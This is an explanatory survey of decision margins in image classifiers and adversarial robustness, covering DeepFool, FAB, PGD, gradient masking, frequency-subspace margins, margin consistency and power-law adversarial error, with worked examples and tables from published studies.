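# Decision margins and adversarial vulnerability: whether the distances to a classifier's boundary explain it, and whether they follow the input representation

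## What is a decision margin, and how does it relate to adversarial examples?

A classifier's decision margin at a given input is the distance to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. Researchers use it to study adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered so slightly that a person may not notice, but enough that the classifier gets them wrong. If an input has a small margin, a small alteration is enough to change its predicted class. One line of research holds that the spread of margins, over inputs and over the directions in which an input can change, explains why neural networks are so vulnerable. Whether this is a substantive claim or only restates the definition depends on how one measures the margin.

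### Classifiers and boundaries

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers such as the brightness values of an image, and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The classifiers in this literature are mostly neural networks, which compute the logits with layers of weighted sums separated by simple non-linear functions. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the logits fit the labels of the training examples. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, apply the same small set of weights to every patch of the image.

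Three image collections come up repeatedly. MNIST holds greyscale handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. ImageNet holds much larger photographs, usually sorted into a thousand classes.

A classifier assigns a class to every possible input, which divides the input space into regions, one or more per class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) explains that, for two classes and a smooth network, the boundary is almost always a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. It is a curve if the input space is a plane, and a 783-dimensional surface for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels.

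### Perturbations and their size

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For an image x, they searched for the smallest change r that makes the network assign x + r to a chosen wrong class, while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. On MNIST, a typical change of about 0.065 per pixel reduced one small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them were still classified correctly. Whether a change causes an error therefore depends on its direction as well as its size.

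A norm measures the size of a change to an input. The ℓ2 norm is the change's ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. An attacker's perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed in a stated norm. A common budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in ℓ∞, which allows every colour value to move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so moving all of them by the full amount gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. A drastic change to a handful of pixels can have the same ℓ2 length but would exceed the ℓ∞ budget.

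### Input margin, logit gap, subspace margin

The input margin is the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction:

margin(x) = min ‖δ‖ over all δ such that the predicted class at x + δ differs from that at x.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, call this quantity the robustness of the classifier at x. Reaching the boundary counts as a change of class, a harmless convention that simplifies the wording.

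The logit gap, which some papers call the logit margin, is the difference between the largest and second-largest logits at x. Computing it takes one run of the network. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* that the exact input margin is intractable for deep networks. Attacks only give upper bounds on it. But the logit gap is not a distance in the input space. Multiplying every logit by ten makes every gap ten times larger without changing the predictions, the boundary or any input margin.

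The subspace margin is the input margin when the change must lie in a chosen set of directions S. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) defined it in *Robustness of classifiers* to cover the cases between worst-case and random noise. It is never smaller than the full input margin in the same norm, because it is a minimum over fewer changes. They proved that if S is a random subspace of m dimensions out of d, its ℓ2 margin is about √(d/m) times the full one, provided the boundary does not curve too much. An attacker restricted to a random subspace with one per cent of the dimensions therefore needs a change about ten times as large. For a single random direction on MNIST, the factor is of the order of √784 = 28, which largely explains why the networks still classified the unreadable digits correctly.

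### The linear case

For a linear classifier one can work all of this out by hand. Take two classes and a score w·x, the sum of the inputs weighted by w, and let the classifier predict one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. The boundary is w·x = 0. A change δ shifts the score by w·δ, so it reaches the boundary when w·δ = −w·x. How small can δ be? Hölder's inequality limits the shift to ‖w‖\* times ‖δ‖, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of w, and some δ always attains that limit. Hence

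input margin = |w·x| / ‖w‖\*.

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual of ℓ∞ is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values, because an attacker who can move every coordinate by ε moves each one in the direction of its weight's sign, which raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

When δ must lie in a subspace S, only P(w), the projection of w onto S, affects how much δ changes the score. The ℓ2 margin in S is therefore |w·x| / ‖P(w)‖₂. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula in its analysis of linear classifiers.

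Let w = (3, 4) and x = (2, −1), so that w·x = 6 − 4 = 2.

| Allowed change | Divide 2 by | Margin | Smallest change that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any direction, ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 0.4 | (−0.24, −0.32) |
| Any direction, ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 | (−2/7, −2/7) |
| First axis only | 3 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | (−2/3, 0) |
| Along (4, −3) only | 0 | infinite | none |

In the last row, the direction (4, −3) is at right angles to w, so moving any distance along it leaves the score unchanged. If a classifier has a huge margin in some direction, its output hardly depends on that direction.

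In this example the ℓ2 margin is 7/5 times the ℓ∞ margin, and the ratio is the same for every x. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, show that changing the norm only rescales a linear classifier's margins by a constant. This does not hold for curved boundaries. Using a parabola as the boundary, they placed a set of points all at ℓ2 distance 1 from it but at many different ℓ∞ distances, so a statement about margins means little without a specified norm.

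A linear classifier with more than two classes has a weight vector for each class. The distance from an input to the boundary between the top class and class k is the difference between their logits divided by the dual norm of the difference between their weight vectors. The input margin is the smallest of these distances. Even for a linear classifier, the nearest boundary may not be the one with the runner-up, the class with the second-highest logit. Suppose the runner-up's logit is 2 below the top logit and its weight difference has dual norm 5, while a third class's logit is 3 below and its weight difference has dual norm 10. The boundary with the runner-up is then 0.4 away, and the boundary with the third class is 0.3 away.

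### Robust accuracy is a margin distribution in disguise

Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and keeps right under every change of size at most ε. Take an input that it gets right. If the input margin there exceeds ε, no permitted change alters the prediction. If the margin is ε or less, some permitted change does. Therefore

robust accuracy at ε = share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and whose input margin exceeds ε.

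Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define the curve of robust accuracy against ε in this way. Suppose a test set has five inputs, one misclassified and the other four with margins of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. Accuracy without an attack is 80%. Robust accuracy is 60% at ε = 0.2 and 20% at ε = 0.5. The curve starts at ordinary accuracy and drops by one input for each margin that ε reaches, so it also gives the distribution of margins over the correctly classified inputs.

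In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.25. This attack is exactly the worst case for a linear model, so about 97% of the images were on the correct side of the boundary but within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.25 from it.

The identity also holds exactly for deep networks, but researchers can only estimate its two sides. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated each side separately for a collection of networks trained to resist attack. They compared the share of correctly classified inputs with an estimated ℓ∞ margin above 8/255 to the robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at the same budget. The two figures differed on average by 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100. Exact measurements would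 have agreed, so the differences reflect the attacks and are not evidence about the theory.

Most published comparisons report robust accuracy at a single budget, which is one point on each classifier's curve, and the curves can cross. When Scionis and colleagues moved ε away from the usual reference value, 17 defences on CIFAR-10 shifted by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows that for any two non-overlapping sets of budgets, one can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust throughout the first set and the other throughout the second. Calling one classifier "more robust" without stating a budget is a claim about the whole distribution of margins, and it may be that neither classifier is more robust at every budget.

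Adversarial training trains a network on inputs that an attack perturbs, at each step, to raise the network's loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) write it as a two-level problem of choosing the weights that minimise the average loss, where the loss at each input is the highest that any change within the budget can cause. The identity shows that, in terms of margins, the aim is to get as many inputs as possible on the correct side of the boundary and further than ε from it.

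### Two claims that could turn out false

The claim that margins govern adversarial vulnerability is therefore true by definition if the margins are exact input margins. It becomes testable when someone predicts the margins from something else or proposes an explanation for them, and researchers have done both.

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) argued in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* that the distribution of logit gaps largely determines how often attacks with a small budget succeed. In the linear formula, a margin is the logit gap divided by a slope, the rate at which changing the input can close the gap. Gaps alone can therefore stand in for margins only if the slope is similar across inputs or varies in a way that preserves the ranking of inputs, which the definitions don't guarantee. The claim would fail if inputs with equal gaps were at very different distances from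 the boundary.

The data claim comes from Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, who hold that a network creates boundaries only along discriminative directions, meaning those along which the training data carry information about the class, and that margins in all other directions stay comparatively large. The alternative is that the architecture or the training algorithm would produce the same pattern of margins with any data. Whether gaps predict margins is a separate question, since they could do so even if the architecture had set the margins.

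To test the data claim on images one needs a list of directions that mean something, and single pixels are a poor choice. The usual one is the discrete cosine transform, or DCT, which writes an image as a weighted sum of fixed cosine patterns. They run from uniform grey through slow gradients to patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel, that is, from low to high spatial frequency. The weights are the DCT coefficients, and an image has as many of them as it has pixels. In the version that *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) sets out, the coefficient X(k₁, k₂) of an N × N image is the sum, over all pixels (n₁, n₂), of the pixel value times c(n₁, k₁) c(n₂, k₂), where

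c(n, k) = a(k) cos(π(2n + 1)k / 2N), with a(0) = √(1/N) and a(k) = √(2/N) for every other k.

For a row of two pixels p and q, this gives the coefficients (p + q)/√2, which measures overall brightness, and (p − q)/√2, which measures contrast. Their squares add up to p² + q². The sum of squares is preserved in the same way for any number of pixels, so a change has the same ℓ2 length in pixels as in coefficients. Its ℓ∞ length can differ between the two, which is one reason work on frequencies tends to measure margins in ℓ2.

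The transform is also reversible, so one can take a perturbation, set all its coefficients outside some band to zero and turn the rest back into pixels. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) does this to confine attacks to low, middle or high frequencies. A band of frequencies is then a subspace S like any other, with its own subspace margin. In natural photographs, most of the information that defines the content is at low frequencies, a fact that *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) takes from JPEG compression. If one reverses the order of the coefficients before training (a frequency flip), that information moves to the high frequencies and, according to the data claim, the small margins will move with it.

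## How are margins measured?

Researchers estimate the input margin of a large neural network because nobody can compute it exactly. Finding the smallest change that alters a prediction is NP-hard, as Croce and Hein (2019) explain in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, so no known method can guarantee an answer in reasonable time as networks grow. The reported margin is usually the size of the smallest change that some attack found. It can be well above the true margin, by an amount that depends on the attack and the network.

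### Bounds from above and from below

The margin is the length of the smallest change to an input that alters the prediction. If an attack finds such a change with length 0.5, then 0.5 is an upper bound on the margin. The margin may be smaller, because the attack may have missed a shorter change.

Verification can give a lower bound on the margin, by proving that no change up to a given radius, say 0.3, alters the prediction. One common method computes, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain every value each unit can take while the input stays within the radius. If the top logit is larger than all the others even in the worst case these ranges allow, the margin is larger than 0.3. The ranges are wider than they need to be, so the proof can fail for an input that is in fact safe. If the proof succeeds and an attack has changed the prediction at a distance of 0.5, the margin lies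 between 0.3 and 0.5.

Some verifiers are exact given enough time, but according to Ngnawé and colleagues, they work in practice only on networks of up to about 100,000 activations (the outputs of the individual units). Methods based on looser ranges are faster, but they too are hard to scale to large transformers or to WideResNets, the wide convolutional networks common in robustness research. Researchers who want margins for a thousand images in twenty sets of directions therefore use an attack. Attacks can err only by overestimating margins and robust accuracy, because they can miss small changes that would alter the classification.

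### DeepFool

The attack behind most of the frequency measurements is DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built on the linear formula for the margin. A neural network isn't linear, but close to any given point it nearly is. For two classes and a score f that is zero on the boundary, the procedure is:

1. At the current point x, compute the score f(x) and its gradient ∇f(x), the list of rates at which the score changes with each input.
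2. Pretend that the score goes on changing at these rates. The boundary is then flat, and the shortest way to it is the step r = −f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂².
3. Take the step. If the predicted class has changed, stop. Otherwise go back to 1 from the new point.

At the end, DeepFool lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. With more than two classes, step 2 computes the distance to a flat boundary for each rival class by dividing the difference between the two logits by the norm of the difference between their gradients. It then moves toward the nearest of these boundaries. For norms other than ℓ2, the division uses the dual norm, as in the linear case.

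DeepFool can overestimate the distance to a curved boundary. Suppose the input is a pair (a, b) and the score is f = 4 − a² − b, so that the boundary is a parabola. At the starting point (1, 0), the score is 3 and the gradient is (−2, −1). The first step is (1.2, 0.6), which leads to (2.2, 0.6), where the score is −1.44. The class has changed, so DeepFool stops and returns a distance of 1.34, or 1.37 after the lengthening. But the nearest point of the parabola is at about (1.94, 0.24), only 0.97 away. The estimate is about 40% too large because the boundary curves towards the starting point and DeepFool doesn't search for a closer point after crossing it.

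DeepFool is greedy and need not find the smallest change, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge. They compared it with the slower search that Szegedy and colleagues had used. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, DeepFool's changes averaged 20% of the length of the image, against 25% for the older search, and it took 110 milliseconds per image instead of more than four seconds. This was a good result for a first practical tool, but the comparison doesn't show how close DeepFool's upper bound is to the true margin.

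To get a subspace margin, one replaces the gradient in step 2 with its projection onto the allowed directions S, so that every step, and therefore their sum, stays within S. Fawzi and colleagues used a search of this kind in their work on random subspaces. They also tried it on a subspace made of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in many positions and sizes, which had about 1/228 as many dimensions as the image. They found a combination of the words that changed the predicted class without visibly changing the image.

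The length of a DeepFool step in S is the score divided by the length of the projected gradient. If changes to the input within S hardly affect the score, the projected gradient is short and the step is long enough to leave the neighbourhood in which the linear approximation holds. The largest subspace margins are therefore likely to be the least exact.

### FAB

Croce and Hein designed the Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack to remove these weaknesses. It uses the same flat approximation of the boundary, with several changes.

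The first concerns the step, in which FAB projects both the current point and the original input onto the flat boundary and moves to a weighted average of the two projections. This keeps pulling the search back towards the original input. The weight on the original input's projection is largest when the current point is far from the boundary. FAB caps this weight (at 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10) because the flat approximation was made at the current point and may be poor further away.

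FAB also continues after the class changes. It moves a tenth of the way back towards the original input and carries on from there, following the boundary while getting closer to the input. When the iterations end, a short search along the straight line between the input and the best point found locates where the line crosses the boundary. In the parabola example, this search alone would reduce DeepFool's 1.34 to 0.99, against a true margin of 0.97. FAB can also restart from random points near the input. It keeps pixel values within the permitted range at each projection, whereas DeepFool ignores the range and clips the result afterwards.

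In tests on an adversarially trained MNIST network, each of these additions lowered the estimated robust accuracy. FAB needs a gradient for every class at each step, which takes a lot of computation with ImageNet's thousand classes, so Croce and Hein added a version that targets one likely rival class at a time.

### Why a fixed budget does not give a distance

DeepFool and FAB are minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that works. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack in adversarial training, instead tries to raise the network's loss as far as possible within a distance ε of the original input. It repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls it back whenever it strays further than ε. The loss usually keeps rising beyond the boundary, so the search tends to continue to the edge of the permitted region, and the size of the resulting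 change then reflects ε more than the distance to the boundary. A successful attack shows that the margin is at most ε, but a failed one doesn't prove that the margin is larger, because PGD may have missed a change within ε that works.

Running PGD repeatedly with different budgets can also give a distance, but it is slow. In Croce and Hein's test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, PGD with 100 restarts took 31,900 seconds to cover five budgets. FAB with 10 restarts took 1,209 seconds, and its distances give the robust accuracy at every budget. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues rejected PGD because they wanted distances. They chose DeepFool over more elaborate minimum-norm attacks because those are slower and harder to tune and, in their view, generally find very similar changes.

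The averages below, from Croce and Hein, show how similar the attacks' results are. Each is the mean estimate of robust accuracy, in per cent, over several networks and five budgets per network. A lower figure means a stronger attack. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Attack | MNIST and CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | MNIST and CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | Restricted ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Restricted ImageNet, ℓ2 |
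|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 58.8 | 56.1 | 35.6 | 45.7 |
| PGD, with restarts | 46.1 | 44.9 | 26.9 | 31.8 |
| FAB, with restarts | 45.5 | 35.6 | 27.8 | 33.2 |

DeepFool did far worse than the best attack. In the worst ℓ2 case on the small images, its estimate of robust accuracy was 91 percentage points above the best attack's. However, two thirds of the networks were adversarially trained, and the table doesn't separate them from the ordinary ones, so the result is a strong reason to distrust DeepFool's margins on adversarially trained networks but a weaker one for ordinary networks. PGD did slightly better than FAB on Restricted ImageNet, so no single attack is best everywhere.

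*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) builds on this last point in a larger comparison. It ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and gave each the same maximum number of calls to the network. For every image it kept the smallest distance that any attack had found, and it scored each attack by how close it came to these smallest distances.

The score uses the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε, which equals the sum of the margins of the correctly classified inputs divided by the number of all inputs. For the earlier example of five inputs, one misclassified and the others with margins of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, the area is 1.3/5 = 0.26. If an attack never succeeded up to ε = 0.6, the area would be 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If an attack finds 0.4 instead of 0.3 for one input and is right about the others, its area is 0.28, and its score is (0.48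 − 0.28)/(0.48 − 0.26), or about 0.91. A score of 1 means that no other attack found a smaller change for any input. The distances may still be larger than the true margins, because even the smallest distance found by a hundred attacks is only an upper bound.

Cinà and colleagues report that very few attacks did better than all their competitors. They also found five programming errors in published attack code. Implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results, so the attack's name alone does not fully specify how a paper's margins were measured.

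### Gradient masking

Nearly all these attacks follow gradients, and a network's gradients can fail to guide an attack to the boundary even when the boundary is close. This problem, called gradient masking, raises the estimated margin without changing the true one.

The simplest way to produce it is to multiply all logits by a large number. This changes no prediction and moves no boundary, but it can disable PGD, which usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. That loss converts the logits into class probabilities. Its gradient is the average of the logits' gradients, weighted by these probabilities, minus the gradient of the correct class's logit. With a logit gap of 5, the runner-up has a probability just under 1%, and the gradient is small but usable. Multiplying the logits by 100 reduces that probability to around 10⁻²¹⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.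 The correct class then has all the probability, so the two terms cancel and the zero gradient gives PGD no direction to move in.

Croce and Hein found that PGD greatly overestimated the robustness of a CIFAR-10 network that another team had proposed as a defence. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, PGD on the cross-entropy loss gave a robust accuracy of 90.2%. The same attack gave 12.9% when they divided the logits by a million, and 2.5% when they also used larger steps. FAB gave 0.3% without any rescaling, so at most 0.3% of the test images were more than 8/255 from the boundary, rather than the 90.2% suggested by the first result.

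This kind of masking doesn't affect FAB, which divides a difference of logits by the norm of a difference of gradients, so any factor common to both cancels. DeepFool's steps use the same ratio. But neither method protects against a gradient that is zero or points the wrong way. If a network first rounds its inputs to a few levels, for example, its score is constant except at jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the flat approximation gives no direction.

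A measured margin can thus rise either because the boundary has moved away from the input or because the attack has become worse at finding it. This matters most when comparing networks before and after a change in training, since the change may affect both the boundary and the attack's success. The usual precaution is to run attacks that work in different ways and keep the smallest distance for each input. Verification would show whether the boundary had moved, but it is feasible only for small networks.

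### Measuring margins by frequency

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measure margins in different directions by running DeepFool in a series of subspaces built with the discrete cosine transform (DCT). An image's DCT coefficients can be arranged in a square, with the lowest frequencies at the top left and the highest at the bottom right. A window of K × K coefficients starts at the top left and moves down the diagonal in steps of T. At each position, the cosine patterns in the window span one subspace, and DeepFool may perturb the image only within it. They record the ℓ2 margin of every sample image in every subspace, then plot the median at each position with the spread across images.

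The settings differ between datasets. The last two columns are calculated from the others, and the last uses the factor √(d/m) that Fawzi and colleagues proved for random m-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space.

| Dataset | Image side | K | T | Sample images | Positions on the diagonal | Margin to expect in a random subspace of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 | 8 | 1 | 1,000 | 21 | 3.5 times the full margin |
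| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 8 | 2 | 1,000 | 13 | 4 times |
| ImageNet | 224 | 16 | 16 | 500 | 14 | 14 times |

All windows for a dataset have the same size. This is essential, because a larger subspace gives an attack more freedom and so a smaller margin, whatever its frequencies. The last column offers a rough yardstick: if the margin in some window is well below it, the classifier is more sensitive to those frequencies than to random directions. (The formula in the paper lists only the K coefficients on each window's own diagonal, while the text describes full K × K blocks. The table assumes full blocks, the same in every colour channel.)

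Neighbouring windows share 49 of their 64 coefficients on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10, so part of the smoothness of the curves for these two datasets comes from the overlap. The ImageNet windows don't overlap. The diagonal contains only patterns whose horizontal and vertical frequencies are similar, so it excludes fine vertical stripes, which have a high frequency in one direction and none in the other. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on a grid of windows over the whole square, with 250 to 500 images, and saw similar trends.

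They also let the attack leave the permitted range of pixel values, so a perturbed image may contain pixels darker than black or brighter than white. They wanted to locate the boundary, so the result didn't need to be a possible image. Removing the limit can shrink a margin but can't enlarge it, because the attack has more changes to choose from, so a large margin at some frequency can't be a side effect of the pixel range. However, these figures are not directly comparable with those from robustness benchmarks, which enforce the range.

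### Why random directions hide the pattern

Measuring margins in random directions instead of the DCT's would not show which directions a classifier depends on. Suppose a linear classifier depends on one direction out of a hundred. A random three-dimensional subspace will almost never contain that direction or be exactly perpendicular to it. On average, the squared length of the weight vector's projection onto the subspace is 3/100 of the vector's squared length, whichever direction the classifier uses. All random subspaces of a given size therefore have margins of the same order. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the margin was about the same at every position when they replaced the DCT with a random basis.

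This control also tests whether the measurement method creates the slope. If DeepFool or the moving window produced a slope regardless of the directions involved, the slope would also appear with the random basis, but it doesn't. The control can't exclude an error in DeepFool that depends on frequency, because the random subspaces mix all frequencies.

The paper inverts a fraction when it puts the margin in a random subspace of S dimensions out of D at the order of √(S/D). It cites earlier work for this, but by the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues, the subspace margin is about √(D/S) times the full margin. The paper's own data agree with the theorem. For a logistic regression (a linear classifier) with D = 100 and S = 3, the median margin was 2.49 along the one direction that carried the class, which is practically the full margin, and 12.08 in a random subspace. The ratio is 4.9, compared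 with the √(100/3) ≈ 5.8 expected from the theorem. A ratio of √(3/100) ≈ 0.17 would put the subspace margin at 0.43, which is impossible because a subspace margin can't be smaller than the full margin.

The difference between 4.9 and 5.8 is within the range the theorem allows, which is wide for very small subspaces. For three dimensions and two classes, the theorem's constants guarantee only that the ratio is between about 2.6 and 26, with a probability of at least 70%. The range narrows quickly as the subspace grows, and from about 250 dimensions the factor √(d/m) is accurate to within about 15%.

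Fawzi and colleagues proved a similar result for curved boundaries, provided the curvature is small. The limit on curvature gets stricter as the subspace gets smaller. They tested the factor on 1,000 images per network. For random subspaces with one hundredth of the dimensions, the predicted factor is 10. The measured ratio was on average 4% above the prediction for VGG-19, a large ImageNet network, and 10% above it for a small CIFAR-10 network. The test supports the factor but doesn't show that the distances are right, because both margins in each ratio come from a DeepFool-like search and an error common to the two would cancel.

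### Does DeepFool create the pattern?

In 2020, a NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues asked how anyone could know that the observed behaviour was not an artefact of DeepFool. DeepFool's error may depend on how much class information a direction carries. If it found nearly the smallest change in informative directions but overshot badly in the others, it could exaggerate a difference in margins or produce one that does not exist. Another reviewer complained that the paper did not explain why it used DeepFool and the DCT.

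In reply, the researchers compared DeepFool with gradient descent on MNIST, using the small convolutional network LeNet. They confined gradient descent to the same subspaces and set no limit on the size of the change. Gradient descent found slightly smaller margins, as one would expect of a stronger attack, and the relative differences between frequency bands stayed the same. The first reviewer raised the paper's rating but still had some concerns about confounding factors.

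The comparison resolves the concern for one network on the easiest of the three datasets. It also fits the geometry, since an error in DeepFool could create the pattern only if it were as large as the differences between the bands. But both attacks follow gradients, so masked gradients could distort both results in the same way. Adversarially trained networks most need checking, because DeepFool did so much worse than FAB on them, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured those with DeepFool too. Repeating the measurements with a version of FAB confined to subspaces would be a straightforward test.

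### When the logit gap can replace the distance

All these methods need many runs of the network for each image, while the logit gap needs only one. The gap can't be used as a distance by itself, because it depends on the scale of the logits. But a ranking is enough for many purposes, and multiplying all the gaps by a common positive factor doesn't change the ranking. If the images with the smallest gaps are also the ones closest to the boundary, the gap shows which predictions are fragile.

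Ngnawé and colleagues turned this into a definition. A network is margin-consistent if, for any two inputs x₁ and x₂,

margin(x₁) ≤ margin(x₂) exactly when gap(x₁) ≤ gap(x₂).

They proved that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every budget ε, there is a threshold λ such that the inputs with a gap of at most λ are exactly the fragile ones, meaning those with a margin of at most ε. In a margin-consistent network, λ for a given set of inputs is the gap of the input with the largest margin that doesn't exceed ε. If the network isn't margin-consistent, no threshold works for some budgets. For example, if input A has a margin of 0.02 and a gap of 3, while input B has a margin of 0.05 and a gap of 2, then only A is vulnerable at ε = 0.03, but any threshold high enough to catch A also catches B.

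No real network meets the definition perfectly, so Ngnawé and colleagues tested how closely 32 networks come to meeting it. Of these networks, 19 were trained on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. For each network, the team used FAB to estimate the ℓ∞ margins of all 10,000 test images. They then compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of image pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The highest τ was 0.86, which corresponds to agreement on 93% of pairs, and τ was at least 0.68 for 30 of the networks.

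The two exceptions, both WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10, had values of 0.28 and 0.43. With a threshold that catches 95% of the images vulnerable at 8/255, the false-alarm rate on safe images is 13% for one of the best CIFAR-10 networks and about 83% for each of the exceptions. Both exceptions were trained with methods that aim to enlarge input margins directly. That may be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the gap would be a less reliable measure of robustness for networks trained this way.

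The gap works for some networks and not others mainly because of how their earlier layers map the input to features. The last layer is linear. It computes the logits from these features, and the distance to the boundary in feature space has an exact formula. The gap is proportional to this distance if the weight vectors of the classes are equally far apart. That condition hardly matters here, since using the exact feature distance instead of the gap raised τ only from 0.28 to 0.32 for the worst network and from 0.82 to 0.84 for one of the best. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers preserve the ranking of distances when they stretch distances by about the same factor around every image, at least in the directions that lead to the boundary. A cap on the stretching isn't enough, because the stretching can be near the cap around one image and far below it around another.

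For the two exceptions, a small additional network trained to predict the margin from the features raised τ to 0.57 and 0.62, so the features contained information about the margin that was missing from the gap.

These results depend on FAB's margin estimates. The estimates closely match robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which is a useful check but a limited one, because FAB is one of AutoAttack's four attacks and the comparison uses a single budget. It would miss errors that don't move an image's margin across 8/255. Estimation errors also affect rankings less than distances. For example, if FAB overestimated every margin by a fifth, τ would not change.

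Even where the ranking is good, a threshold chosen for one network can't be used for another. At the same budget of 8/255, the gap below which Ngnawé and colleagues would flag a CIFAR-10 image ranged from 1.2 for one network to 11.0 for another. A gap of 5 would count as safe in the first network and fragile in the second. Comparing the average gaps of two networks therefore doesn't show which is more robust, unless one also knows how quickly their logits change with the input.

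In a follow-up, *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to medicine. They trained networks to distinguish subtypes of lung cancer on 143 microscope slides, giving extra weight to slides with small logit gaps. They report Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation, which they present as a measure of how well the feature space and the logits agree. That agreement concerns only the last layers of the network, so the correlations don't show that slides with small gaps are close to the boundary in pixel space. The drop from training to validation suggests that even this agreement is partly specific to the training slides.

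The evidence for margin consistency also comes almost entirely from networks trained to resist attack. Ngnawé and colleagues left out ordinary networks because nearly all images lie so close to those networks' boundaries that there is little point in sorting them into vulnerable and safe. They add that very long training may weaken the property. When a network continues to train after it has fitted all its training examples, the features of each class tend to shrink towards a single point, which could erase the differences that encode the distance to the boundary. The link between gaps and vulnerability therefore needs separate evidence for ordinary networks, which Cubuk and colleagues try to supply with a mean-field argument.

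## Does the distribution of logit gaps explain how often attacks succeed?

The distribution of logit gaps partly explains how often attacks succeed when perturbations are very small. Cubuk and colleagues found that accuracy loss grows with the allowed perturbation size in nearly the same way for every network they tried, and they traced this regularity to the distribution of logit gaps. The regularity is well supported, but almost any smooth distribution of gaps would produce it. The loss also depends on how steeply the logits respond to the input, which the theory replaces with a single average.

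### The power law

Cubuk and colleagues measured adversarial error, which is the accuracy on unaltered images minus the accuracy under an attack with budget ε. Like the curve of robust accuracy, the curve of adversarial error against ε gives the distribution of input margins, or as much of it as the attack can find.

Three of their attacks push an image away from its correct label. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. A variant takes one step of ℓ2 length ε along the gradient, and PGD takes 20 smaller steps. The least-likely-class attack does not use the correct label, and takes one step that moves every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the loss for the class with the smallest logit. Budgets are on the brightness scale from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8 is the usual 8/255.

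At small budgets the adversarial error followed a power law, A·ε^B, with these exponents B:

| Data and networks | Attack | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, several large networks | FGSM | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, a 32-layer network | FGSM | 0.99 |
| MNIST, linear, fully connected and convolutional networks | FGSM | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| MNIST, one fully connected network | ℓ2 step; FGSM; PGD | 1.1; 1.2; 1.3 |
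| MNIST with shuffled labels | FGSM | 1.2 |
| ImageNet, several large networks | Least likely class | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Least likely class | 1.8 to 2.5 |

With an exponent of 1, doubling the budget doubles the accuracy lost. With an exponent of 2, it quadruples it.

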